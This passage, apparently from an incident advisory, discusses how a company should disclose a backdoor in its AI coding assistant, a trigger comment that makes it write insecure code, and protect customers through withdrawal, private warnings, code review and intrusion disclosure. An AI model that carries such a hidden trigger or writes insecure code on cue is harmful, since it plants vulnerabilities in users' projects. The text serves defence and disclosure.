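- the exact comment, so that they can search their projects for it
- what kind of insecure code the assistant wrote, with an example of a correct version
- what the company has not ruled out, including a second trigger.

The company should withdraw the faulty release before it publishes the comment. Otherwise anyone who can add a line to a shared project could use the comment to make the assistant write insecure code there. Customers who run their own copy need a private warning first, with time to replace it. If the company keeps prompts, it can also search them and contact the customers whose requests contained the comment.

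Code that the assistant wrote without the comment is less worrying, because in those tests it was insecure about as often as the previous release's code. Customers should still review code that handles passwords, payments or personal data, and they shouldn't rely on a security scanner alone, since CodeQL missed many of the planted files in the CodeTracer tests.

Customers can start these checks without knowing who corrupted the assistant. The cause matters to them mainly because an intruder who reached the training data may also have reached their data. If the company has not ruled out an intrusion, it should tell them so and say which of their records an intruder could have opened with the stolen login.
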